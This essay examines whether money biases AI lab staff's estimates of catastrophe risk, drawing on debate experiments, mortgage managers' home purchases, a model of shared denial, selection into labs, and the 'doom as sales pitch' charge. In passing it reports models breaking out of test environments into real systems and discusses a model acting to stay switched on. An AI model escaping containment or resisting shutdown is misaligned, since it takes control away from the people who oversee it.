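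In some of the tournaments, the researchers offered €50 instead of €5 for certain answers, with no clear effect. Experienced debaters were less biased about the facts, with a gap of about 4 points compared with 10 for the others, but they were just as overconfident about their side's chances. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored higher. This suggests one way that sincerity can benefit a founder, since she may deliver her pitch better if she believes it.

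Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the effects they found were about 21% as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. They suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked unusually polarising topics and that journals may have preferred to publish large effects.

Effects of this size could explain some of the disagreement about AI risk, but not most of it. If two sides differ by seven points around 50%, one says about 53.5% and the other 46.5%, so their odds differ by a factor of about 1.3. The same factor would reduce a risk estimate of 10% to about 8%, and an effect as large as the laboratory average would reduce it to roughly 3%. Moving someone from 20% to 1% would take a 25-fold change in the odds. The comparison is rough, and years at a company may well bias people more than 15 minutes of preparation, but the bias would have to be far stronger than the debaters' to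 turn Dario Amodei's estimate into Jensen Huang's.

### What mortgage traders did with their own homes

The stakes in these experiments were small compared with the enormous stakes on Wall Street before the 2008 financial crisis. After the crisis, people asked whether Wall Street insiders had known of the danger, as critics now ask about insiders at AI companies. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, investigated this without relying on what the insiders said. They took the names of midlevel managers from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitization, the business of bundling mortgages into securities for investors, and used public records to trace the homes these managers had bought and sold.

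House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. A manager who expected the crash might have kept quiet about it at work to protect her bonus, but she had no such reason to buy a second house. If she was very sure, she would have sold property before prices fell. Even if she couldn't predict the timing, she could have avoided buying more.

The researchers compared the managers with lawyers who did not specialise in real estate and with financial analysts who did not cover homebuilders. The analysts were an especially useful comparison because they worked at similar firms and probably also received large bonuses in those years, so bonuses alone couldn't easily explain any difference in what the two groups bought.

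The managers showed little sign of having seen the crash coming. Between 2004 and 2006 they put more money into housing, mostly by buying second homes or moving to more expensive houses, and their property did significantly worse than that of the lawyers and analysts. Managers whose employers' shares did badly in the crisis did particularly poorly with their own homes.

The study separates sincere error from deceit by looking at the managers' personal decisions. A liar and an honest optimist would recommend the same bonds at work, but the liar would have strong reason to follow her real beliefs in her private life. Most of these managers seem to have believed in the housing market.

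The study doesn't show why the managers believed in the housing market. Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who weighed all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble. But a preliminary version of the paper (Cheng, Raina and Xiong 2012) reported that real estate lawyers had done better with their own homes than the managers, so perhaps a knowledgeable outsider could have seen more. The researchers also couldn't tell whether some managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housing stocks. The finding also rests on a single crash.

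Emails disclosed in later lawsuits show that some insiders did doubt particular products, calling mortgage securities garbage. But a trader can think a particular bond is worthless and still expect house prices to rise, just as an engineer can make fun of her company's safety tests without expecting a catastrophe. Bénabou cites a related study of the banks, which kept many of these securities on their own books. Their analysts understood fairly well what would happen if house prices fell, but considered a fall very unlikely. A developer who agrees that losing control of AGI would be a disaster, but puts the chance below 1%, could be making the same kind of mistake.

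This test is hard to repeat with AI. A trader who expects house prices to fall can sell her house, but a researcher who secretly expects extinction can't protect herself by selling anything. She might stop saving for retirement, but a colleague who expects AI to make everyone rich might do the same, so that choice wouldn't show which outcome she expects.

### How denial spreads through an organisation

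The economist Bénabou built a mathematical model in which a group, such as a large lab, can be less realistic than the people in it, even though colleagues often catch one another's mistakes. In the model, people working on a joint project receive bad news about it. Each of them can accept the news and stop, or explain it away and carry on. Those who explain it away put more effort into a harmful project, but they are spared the dread of expecting it to fail.

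Her choice depends partly on what the others do. If they carry on and this makes her own future worse, the truth becomes more painful, and she has more reason to avoid it. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It doesn't happen when the others' optimism benefits her even if the news is bad, as it might in a sports team, because their efforts then make the truth easier to bear.

An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose that if everyone continues, each person will gain 10 if the project is sound and lose 10 if it is flawed. Half of that gain or loss depends on her own choice and half on her colleagues' choices. Continuing also takes effort, which counts as a loss of 1. Before the outcome, she feels hope or dread equal to half the gain or loss she expects. Everyone began 90% sure that the project was sound, and anyone who explains away the bad news returns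 to that belief. The news is right, and the project is flawed. The table gives her total payoff, including the hope or dread.

| | She accepts the news | She explains it away |
|---|---|---|
| Her colleagues accept it | 0 | −1.75 |
| Her colleagues explain it away | −7.5 | −7 |

If her colleagues stop, she does best to stop too, because explaining the news away would take 1 in effort and cause 5 in damage, while giving her only 4.25 worth of false hope. But if they carry on, accepting the news leaves her with a loss of 5 that she can't prevent and 2.5 of dread, for a total loss of 7.5. Explaining it away raises the first loss to 10 and takes 1 in effort, but replaces the dread with 4 worth of hope. Her total loss is then 7, which is slightly better.

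The same group, with the same evidence and pay, can therefore settle into either realism or denial. This could help to explain why AI companies with similar incentives disagree about the risk. In another version of the model, leaders influence their subordinates more than their subordinates influence them, and the subordinates adopt their leaders' attitude. Staff at a company whose chief executive warns of catastrophe might then take the danger seriously, while equally well-informed staff elsewhere dismiss it. Rival companies can also affect a researcher's beliefs in the way colleagues do. If she expects other labs to build AGI whatever she does, concluding that it will be deadly brings her dread and little benefit.

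The model predicts more denial where people's fortunes are more closely tied to the group and where leaving is hard. It also predicts more denial around new and complex technologies that usually make money but occasionally cause a disaster. AI labs fit this description well, and unvested shares tie employees to them more tightly. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, company stock made up an average of 58% of employees' pension portfolios. Employees could have sold the stock at almost any point, but most never did.

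The evidence for shared denial is weaker than the evidence for individual bias. Bénabou wrote that there was not yet any formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries, such as those into NASA's two space shuttle disasters. Investigators write such reports after something has gone wrong and rarely study optimistic organisations that turned out to be right, so the cases can't show how often shared optimism is a mistake.

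### Whether fear for their own lives keeps lab staff accurate

An AI catastrophe would kill the people who built the AI along with everyone else. Lab employees would therefore seem to have the best possible reason to estimate the risk correctly. That incentive should be strong enough to remove a bias that might persist despite a €50 prize for accuracy.

However, high personal stakes don't reliably produce accurate beliefs. The mortgage managers bore the losses on their own homes and still misjudged the market. Bénabou notes that many people avoid medical checkups, or refuse tests for HIV and genetic cancer risks, even where testing is anonymous and everyone has health insurance. The possibility of death gives them a reason both to find out the truth and to avoid it. In his model, a worse disaster can make people face the truth if their own actions affect the outcome enough. If each person's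 actions have very little effect, it can instead push a realistic group into denial, because the truth becomes more frightening while one person's mistake still does little damage.

A person may also see the danger accurately and go ahead. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of someone deciding whether to release the largest model yet. She thinks there is a 1% chance that it threatens humanity, and calling off the project would badly damage her career. If she values humanity's future at ten times her career, a 1% chance of losing that future matters to her only a tenth as much as her career does (0.01 × 10), so she releases the model. Stopping would make sense to her only if she valued humanity's future at more than a hundred times her career. If she thinks another team would release a similar model anyway, she has even less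 reason to stop.

AI Impacts is explaining why people might take a known risk, which requires no self-deception. Whether they have a reason to estimate the risk accurately depends on how much a wrong belief would hurt them personally. Suppose an employee values her own life at $10 million and has $4 million in unvested shares, and that changing her mind would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in 100,000. She would lose an expected $100 by being wrong, but she could lose the $4 million if she came to the right belief and concluded that she ought to resign.

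The calculation changes if she cares about strangers. One chance in 100,000 of saving eight billion people amounts to 80,000 lives saved on average, which gives anyone who takes that number seriously a strong reason to want the truth. The head of a lab, who might change the risk by a whole percentage point, also has a strong reason. By the same reckoning, a mistake would cost the lab head only $100,000 personally, which is trivial next to a large stake in the company, but it would kill 80 million people on average. Fear of a catastrophe therefore keeps people honest with themselves to a degree that depends less on whether they would die in it than on how much they care about everyone else who would.

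Caring about accuracy helps, though not always. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments to others generally thought more carefully and relied less on first impressions. But several biases persisted, apparently because people had no better method to switch to. There is likewise no established method for estimating the risk from superintelligence. People also reasoned better if they were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments, but being told afterwards made no difference. So if a lab waits until testing is finished to ask its researchers to defend their risk estimates, it may be too late to improve their reasoning.

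## The reply that beliefs came first and drew people into the labs

Defenders of the AI industry say that people at the labs usually formed their views on AI before they applied for the job. Unvested shares can't have biased an opinion that someone held before applying. On the defenders' account, the labs' short timelines and low risk estimates are a selection effect, because people who think AGI is distant or disastrous mostly work elsewhere or soon leave.

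### How joining and leaving can create the pattern

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers fall into five groups of 200, whose members put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%. The average estimate is 10%. If everyone at 10% or below joins a lab and everyone else refuses, the lab's 600 staff have an average estimate of about 5.7%, and the 400 who stayed out average 16.5%. People with shares in AI would then rate the risk about a third as high as people without shares.

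Timelines add a second filter. If half of each group expects AGI within ten years and the other half doesn't apply, the lab now has 300 staff. Their average risk estimate is still 5.7%, but all of them have short timelines. Two in three researchers in the lab combine a short timeline with a risk estimate of 5% or less, compared with one in five in the field as a whole.

This assumes that timelines and risk estimates are unrelated, which is unlikely, because someone who expects AGI soon also expects less time to make it safe. If short timelines are instead more common among the worried, rising in equal steps from 30% of the most relaxed group to 70% of the most worried, the lab has 240 staff, whose risk estimates average 6.3%. The share of the field that combines a short timeline with a risk estimate of 5% or less falls to 14%, but 58% of the lab's staff still do.

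Some people join a lab because they think the risk is high and want to reduce it. In the simpler version, if half of the 200 researchers with short timelines in the two most worried groups joined for this reason, they would add 100 people to the lab's 300 and raise its average risk estimate to 8.4%. If all 200 joined, the average would be 10%, the same as in the whole field. A lab that attracted only people with estimates of 10% or above would average 14.3%.

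Selection can therefore explain why AI companies disagree with one another about the risk. But the model can produce 5.7%, 8.4% or 14.3% from the same 1,000 researchers by changing who joins, so it would fit almost any industry. To know whether it describes the actual AI industry, we need to know what people thought before they had much to gain.

### What two founders said before they had companies

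In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that company leaders who warn about AI today gave the "exact same warnings" years ago, when they had no companies to promote and often no job in the field. He is defending people who say AI is dangerous, not people who say it is safe, but the documents he cites are useful for judging both groups because they are dated.

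One is a conversation from October 2013 between Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how to make a future superintelligence safe. Amodei and two others questioned MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the 62-page transcript before publishing it, so it is better evidence of his positions than of his exact words.

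Amodei took the subject seriously enough to argue about it at length, but he was one of the sceptics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the institute, described an AI whose real goal is to produce smiling faces, not happiness. While it is weak, it can only get people to smile by making them happy, so its programmers think it works as they intended. Once it is powerful enough, it fills the universe with smiling faces. Amodei found this implausible. According to the transcript from MIRI (2014), he suspected that many of the AIs capable of ending the world would first make some cruder mistake about how the world works, and fail before they could do much harm. An AI that worked properly might therefore also be safe. Yudkowsky replied that although a safe AI has to work, an AI can work without being safe.

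Amodei also thought people might build a system that only answers questions, inspect its reasoning, and reject any plan they didn't like. Someone could use these arguments to defend a low risk estimate today, and Amodei made them when he had no AI company or job in AI. That is decent evidence that a person can find them convincing without being paid to.

They also show that Alexander's phrase is an overstatement. In 2013 Amodei gave no probability of catastrophe and no date for AGI. He came closest to a timeline when he said that somebody, probably Google, might match human vision within 10 or 20 years.

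By July 2017 Amodei was working at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 55 staff, funded by donations. Wiblin (2017) interviewed him in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. Amodei said he had joined because of the talented researchers and because it seemed a good place to think about safety, which puts him among the people who join a lab to reduce the risk. He also said he had no interest in getting rich from AGI, since it would change so much that a larger share of the money would hardly matter.

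His views in 2017 were more relaxed than his reputation now suggests. He told Wiblin that AGI would definitely come "eventually", but didn't say when. He could see no reason in principle why it couldn't destroy humanity, but he called this a "tail risk" and disagreed with people at MIRI who thought it the likely outcome. He guessed that there was perhaps a better than 50% chance that the way to make AI safe would become clear as AGI approached. He said safety research was worth doing anyway, just as a fire alarm is worth installing even though the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue.

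Shane Legg's record is much more informative about timelines. Legg co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, now part of Google, in 2010. The year before, the blogger Al Fin reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. At the end of 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg wrote that he was leaving his prediction unchanged.

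Legg also answered questions from Alexander Kruel, who began asking researchers about the subject in 2011, according to LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*. Assuming no disaster interrupted progress, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The middle of his forecast had hardly moved since 2009, but he now thought a long delay more likely. He left a 10% chance for the years after 2050, whereas his 2009 range had left only 5% for the years after 2036, if arrival before the range was as likely as arrival after it.

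Legg has since become a senior figure at one of the world's richest companies, and his date is still about the same. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives even odds to "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can do the mental tasks most people can typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also do things like devise new scientific theories, three to six years later. If he meant full AGI by "human-level" in 2009, his date has moved to the early 2030s, still within his original range.

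So if money made Legg's timeline short, it must have done so before he had much of it. He was about to start a company to build AGI, which gave him some incentive to believe that AGI was possible soon. But that incentive was tiny compared with the one he acquired later, and the later one made little visible difference to his timeline.

Legg told Kruel that if people built AI badly, the chance of human extinction within a year or so of its reaching human level might be 5% or 50%. He said he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his greatest worry for the century, just ahead of an engineered disease.

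These records therefore support only part of the reply. Legg had a short timeline before the money came, and both men were concerned about safety. Sam Altman also wrote about the danger in 2015, before OpenAI existed. The closest thing to an early low risk estimate is Amodei's "tail risk", which may have meant a few percent, but he never gave a figure and was arguing for more safety work at the time. For Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, who dismiss the danger today, the reply would require different documents, showing that they were optimistic before their companies had much money at stake in AI.

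The choice of cases is also a problem. People look up what Legg said in 2009 because he went on to found DeepMind. Someone else may have made the same forecast, then failed to raise money and changed her mind, but nobody would quote her. The examples of two famous founders can show that beliefs sometimes come first, but not how often.

### Why a sincere early belief can still be wrong

Legg based his forecast partly on the expectation that computers performing a billion billion operations a second would be common by 2020. The first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard ranking did so in 2022. His date for AGI may still prove accurate, but holding a belief for a long time, and before there was money in it, doesn't make it true.

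If everyone in the five groups of researchers who puts the risk at 10% or below joins the lab, the lab's average estimate is 5.7% whether the true risk is 1% or 50%, because the average depends only on who took the job. The staff may find it reassuring that 600 well-informed colleagues all put the risk at 10% or less, but they would see the same agreement whatever the true risk was, because researchers with higher estimates turned the job down.

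An outsider can partly correct for this. If each researcher's estimate is the true risk plus some error, the people with the lowest estimates have probably, on the whole, underestimated the risk. The outsider should therefore move the lab's average estimate up towards the average for the whole field. She should also move down the average from a safety organisation that only worried people join.

Selection also affects which arguments people hear. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere makes this complaint about people who think AI will probably kill everyone. He quotes fellow forecasters who compare them to Christian apologists writing in defence of their faith. People who hear the case for AI doom and think it is nonsense usually move on to something else, and hardly any spend years writing rebuttals. As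 a result, critics with only first thoughts face believers who have a polished answer to each common objection.

The believers can then win nearly every argument without having the better case. Sempere describes enthusiasts who say that each newcomer doubts them for a different reason, and that they can persuade her by talking through that reason. They may persuade everyone they meet even though nobody has weighed all the doubts together against the theory. The theory could still be true. One of the forecasters points out that biologists who defend evolution are also better prepared than most of the people they argue with, and Sempere himself puts the chance of doom at around 10%.

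The same thing can happen at a lab where most people think AI is controllable. Its staff will have practised answers to the usual worries and will notice that visitors rarely have a good response, but the researchers who could have pressed them harder work elsewhere.

When any one group can act alone, the most optimistic researcher's view may matter more than the average researcher's. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne version of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the others' caution doesn't keep it secret.

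Suppose ten groups are able to create a machine that would be a terrible mistake to build, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe enough. If they err independently, the chance that at least one builds it is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With twenty groups, the chance is 88%, even though each group is as careful as before. The group that goes ahead will probably sincerely believe the machine is safe enough, but this shouldn't reassure anyone, because the group is building it as a result of misjudging its safety the most.

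Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg think that anyone in this position should take the others' restraint as evidence. If nine competent groups have declined to build something that a founder is ready to build, she should ask what they noticed that she didn't. Bostrom and his coauthors suggest that she generally defer to the group, for instance by accepting a majority vote, even if she remains convinced that she is right.

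The curse is weaker if the groups' errors are correlated, as those of AI labs may be, because the labs read the same papers and hire from the same universities. The group that goes ahead also need not have the lowest risk estimate. A lab that puts the risk at 20% may build AGI because it is optimistic about itself and expects a less careful rival to build it otherwise. Employees at several competing labs seem to believe that the world is safer with their own company in the lead, and most of them must be wrong.

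### Investors, departures and the rest of the staff

Founders also need investors to fund them. With the figures used earlier, AGI in three years is worth about nine times as much today as AGI in fifteen, so a fund choosing between two equally able founders has good reason to back the one who expects it sooner. Imagine 100 founders, all honest, of whom 20 expect AGI within five years. If investors fund half of those 20 and one in twenty of the others, they fund 14 companies, and founders who expect AGI within five years run 10 of them, or 71%, compared with their 20% share of all the founders.

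In this example, money has produced the pattern without changing anyone's mind. If the reply is right, the founders were not lying or deceiving themselves. But commercial incentives may still have shaped which views prevail in the industry, because investors may have decided which believers got to run a company. This theory is hard to check because there is little record of the founders whom investors turned down.

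Investors seem less selective about risk estimates. Anthropic has raised enormous sums under a chief executive who talks about catastrophe, so a high estimate evidently doesn't prevent a lab from getting funded. The source of the money may also matter. In 2017, Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's main donors were Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder. Donors who expect no profit may find it easier to prefer a cautious lab than investors who have to repay their own backers.

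People who leave can change a lab as much as people who join. Alexander describes a struggle at OpenAI between a faction around Amodei that cared most about safety and one around Greg Brockman that cared most about the business. He cites a *New Yorker* article about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of labs to prevent a catastrophic arms race. As Hedley remembers it, Brockman kept asking how they could raise more money and win. This is one side's recollection, retold by a writer who sympathises with it.

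Amodei and several colleagues later left and founded Anthropic. If the 100 people who had joined the imaginary 400-person lab because they were worried left in a similar split, the old lab's average estimate would drop from 8.4% to 5.7%, and the new lab's average would start at 16.5%. A journalist comparing the two companies might conclude that one had a culture of denial and the other a culture of alarm, even though no employee's beliefs had changed.

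Slower attrition has a similar effect. If 30% of the worried staff and 10% of the others quit each year, the worried share falls from 25% of the original 400 staff to about 14% of those who remain after three years. Some researchers have given up valuable shares to resign from labs over safety, so at least some of this attrition is real.

Much less is known about what the remaining staff think. In one online discussion, a commenter called it "insane", though not surprising, that most people at the labs apparently didn't take their own leaders' talk of extinction seriously. An OpenAI employee replied that this was normal, and suggested that most people at Amazon probably have no strong opinion about the future of delivery drones. The employee said that most staff see the work as a job and think more about their pay, colleagues and families than about where the technology is going.

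The same employee said that many people who worry about extinction refuse to work at OpenAI, and that those who do join often find it stressful or feel sidelined, and leave. Another participant objected that a company which puts off worried applicants and sidelines worried staff is selecting against them, whether or not anyone intends it. This is informal testimony, mostly from one person at one company, and nobody in the discussion produced a survey.

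If the account is roughly right, selection by belief explains the founders much better than it explains their employees. In 2017, Amodei said that a large fraction of his 55 or so colleagues thought in terms of eventually reaching AGI, and that most considered safety at least worth thinking about. The OpenAI employee says the company has since roughly doubled in size during each year of his or her time there. At that rate, more than half of the staff at any time have been there for less than a year, and after five years the original members are at most 3% of the total. New arrivals bring habits from Google or Amazon, and many may have come for the salary or the interesting problems.

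Such people may never have looked into the question of risk. They would still give a number if surveyed, but it would be a mistake to read a low estimate from them as the view of an expert who has studied the danger and found it small. Sempere adds that researchers in the industry may already have absorbed the arguments of people who worry about AI, which makes it hard to discover what they would have concluded from working with the models alone.

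The gap between leaders and staff also counts against the view that larger financial stakes lead people to give lower risk estimates. Founders own far more of their companies than engineers do, yet at some labs the founders are the ones talking about the risk of extinction.

### When one person changes her mind

Selection can change a lab's average risk estimate without changing any employee's estimate. If a researcher put the risk at 15% before she joined a lab and puts it at 3% five years later, new evidence, her colleagues or her shares may have changed her mind, but selection can't have. A lab's average can therefore fall because of who joins or because employees revise their estimates, and only someone who followed the same employees for years could tell which was responsible.

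An estimate can be biased even if it hasn't changed. Suppose a founder thought the risk was 2% when she started her company, and the evidence since then should have raised her estimate to 10%. If she still says 2%, selection may explain her original estimate, and motivated reasoning may explain why she hasn't revised it.

Amodei seems to have changed his mind. In 2017 he called extinction a tail risk and said that he wasn't trying to slow AI down. He now puts the chance of disaster at 10% to 25%, and Alexander links to a recent essay by Amodei on the need to pace the most advanced work. The earlier phrase is too vague to compare exactly with the later figures, which may include disasters short of extinction. But his warnings have grown stronger as his company has grown more valuable, and one would expect the opposite if his shares were making him complacent. The models' rapid improvement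 may have persuaded him, though his critics think that alarm has become useful to him.

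## The opposite charge that warnings of danger are the sales pitch

Dario Amodei's critics say that an AI executive can grow more alarmed as his company grows more valuable because high risk estimates are profitable. They argue that a product dangerous enough to end humanity must also be extraordinarily powerful. Alexander rejects this and describes two other versions of the charge. In one, companies talk about extinction to distract from the harm that AI does now. In the other, which he considers the most popular, they do so to persuade governments to entrust AI to a few large firms and shut out everyone else.

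### Danger as an advertisement for power

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. The British socialist writer Richard Seymour applies the word to AI in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that researchers who speak of its "goals" are using shorthand for a regular pattern in its output. In his view, people who predict extinction forget this and imagine the goal as a force inside the machine that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on. Such a machine would seem to deserve an enormous share of society's resources. The danger also gives each company a reason to exist, since its founders can say that if conscientious people don't build the machine, worse people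 will.

Seymour's point about goals concerns whether the warnings are true, and it is weaker than it looks. A thermostat has no desires, but it will still heat an empty house. If a model regularly acts to stay switched on, its operators have a problem whether or not they call the cause a goal.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the most valuable companies in history have to sell the most powerful technology in history, or investors would wonder what they were paying for. He jokes that if AI can destroy civilization, it can surely answer your work emails. He points out that Elon Musk and others signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is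 Also a Sales Pitch* similarly complains that Anthropic warns of dangers and then raises tens of billions.

But money also went to people who gave no warning. In the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Nvidia's value rose about eightfold, to $3.4 trillion, while Jensen Huang was saying that AI had never worried him. Investors may have been responding to the products and ignoring what anyone said about extinction.

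Still, a warning could pay in theory, even if investors believed it. The earlier formula for the value of AGI to a company included q, the chance that a government blocks it. If s is the chance that AI kills everyone, investors included, the formula becomes

value today = (1 − s) × (1 − q) × X ÷ (1 + r)^T.

Raising s from zero to 10% reduces the value by only 10%. If the same warning leads an investor to expect AGI to be worth 50% more, the value rises by 35% overall (0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35). If q starts at zero, the warning stops raising the value only if it also pushes q, the chance of a ban, above about 26%. This calculation treats the investor's own death as just another way to lose money, but it shows why an estimate of 10% need not deter investors.

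The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks that a product which may make you unemployable and then kill you has a terrible pitch to customers. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a company advertising a microwave oven that paralyzes its owners and might do much worse. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who accuses AI companies of "doom trolling", makes a similar comparison in *Dear AI Companies*. He asks readers to picture Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can't do anything about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

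Newport means to criticise the companies, but his example also shows a limit of the marketing theory. A truck that catches fire is defective, and the fire wouldn't make anyone think it had a better engine. AI is unusual because some of its dangers come from the abilities that customers want. A model that can break into a bank's computers can probably also find the flaws that the bank needs to fix. Warnings about what a model can do may therefore advertise it, but an admission that its makers can't control it sounds much more like an admission that the product is defective.

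### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In the summer of 2026, as PBS reported, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their tests. The best-known warning of the year came on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, resigned in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence that could improve itself. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He expected people to call this publicity and said that it was "not a marketing stunt".

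His complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the labs' safety work inadequate given the pressure on the companies, not fake. He said that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later.

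Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026).

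Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and many people took the warnings for advertising. Seymour wrote on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game, a remark Leigh Phillips quotes in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). In a longer article a week after the resignation, Seymour accepted that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. He thereby dropped the accusation of lying and kept only a claim about whom their beliefs help.

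Coxon's finances support the concession. He left Anthropic after four months with no shares, because employees had to stay for six before any vested. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. If he had wanted to profit from alarm, he could have waited until early November, collected his first shares and posted his warning in the month of the sale.

He still owned equity in OpenAI, and a warning that made every AI company look powerful might have raised its value, but the rise would have had to be large to make up for the shares he gave up. If he gave up $1 million in Anthropic shares and held $2 million in OpenAI's, his post would have had to raise OpenAI's value by 50% for him to break even, and the post accused OpenAI of recklessness. He may also have gained in other ways, since an audience of that size is useful to anyone who wants to write or campaign.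 He said he was leaving the industry altogether. His departure is good evidence that he believes the danger is real, though people also give up fortunes for false beliefs.

Hubinger's case is less clear, because he stayed at the company and presumably has shares. Seymour describes his statement as company-approved, but The Next Web describes it as unprompted and treats the number as his personal estimate. A salesman might boast that his product could destroy the world, but he would be unlikely to add, as Hubinger did, that his employer has no plan to prevent it.

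The company itself took the more conventional course. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said that Anthropic had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about both "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". That reply has a little of each message in it, but it mostly offers reassurance. (The company did later list existential risks in its S-1, where the law requires it to warn investors.)

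### Attention to present harms

A version of the charge popular on the left is that the warnings are a distraction. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the threat of an apocalypse misdirects both public opposition and government regulation. Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that AI is already causing havoc, and that exaggerating its abilities has encouraged people to rely on it in war and health care, where mistakes can kill. The technology journalist Brian Merchant, who has long accused the industry of "doom marketing", wants people to worry about the companies. His *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) lists AI systems that hacked other businesses, kill lists that AI generated for the government, and products that companies sell explicitly to replace workers.

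These harms deserve attention whether or not extinction is likely. But critics who say that warnings distract from them need evidence that people who worry more about extinction worry less about other harms. Events after Coxon's post suggest they don't. Tyler Johnston, who is sympathetic to the safety groups, cites polling in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that shows AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than in the previous year. Two months later, voters still opposed data centers in nearly every local ballot measure, mostly for reasons unrelated to extinction. Nobody knows how much the extinction debate contributed to those results, but it evidently didn't stop the public from being angry about other things. Merchant, who thinks the fear of extinction is mistaken, expects it to help the movement against the technology companies.

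Phillips, writing as a socialist, thinks the left should take both kinds of harm seriously. He accepts that the industry has a record of hype, and that earlier predictions of doom, such as self-copying nanomachines turning the world into "grey goo", did not come true. But he argues that false alarms don't rule out a real danger, since the wolf does eventually come in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

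### Rules that only large firms can meet

Safety rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors if complying costs everyone about the same. Suppose a law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but half for a startup that brings in $40 million. A large company might therefore be willing to exaggerate a danger to get such a law.

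US Vice President JD Vance suspects something like this. In September he said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and compared it to a Trojan horse (quoted in Rupar, 2026). Matthew Petti makes a libertarian argument in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that concentrate AI in fewer hands and make it less transparent.

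The details of the proposed laws matter to this charge. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) draws on Politico's reporting to describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered members of Congress in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Merchant calls the bill a bad joke because it would allow the government to do so little.

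Vance's suspicion and Merchant's complaint are hard to combine. A startup whose models can't help anyone make a biological weapon would have little to fear from such a bill, so the bill would be a clumsy way to crush small competitors. A weak law could still help Anthropic by heading off a stronger one. But the company would then want legislators worried enough to pass a law but not a strict one, and an employee who talks about killing all humans risks worrying them too much.

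Large companies have also fought rules that fell mainly on them. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047.

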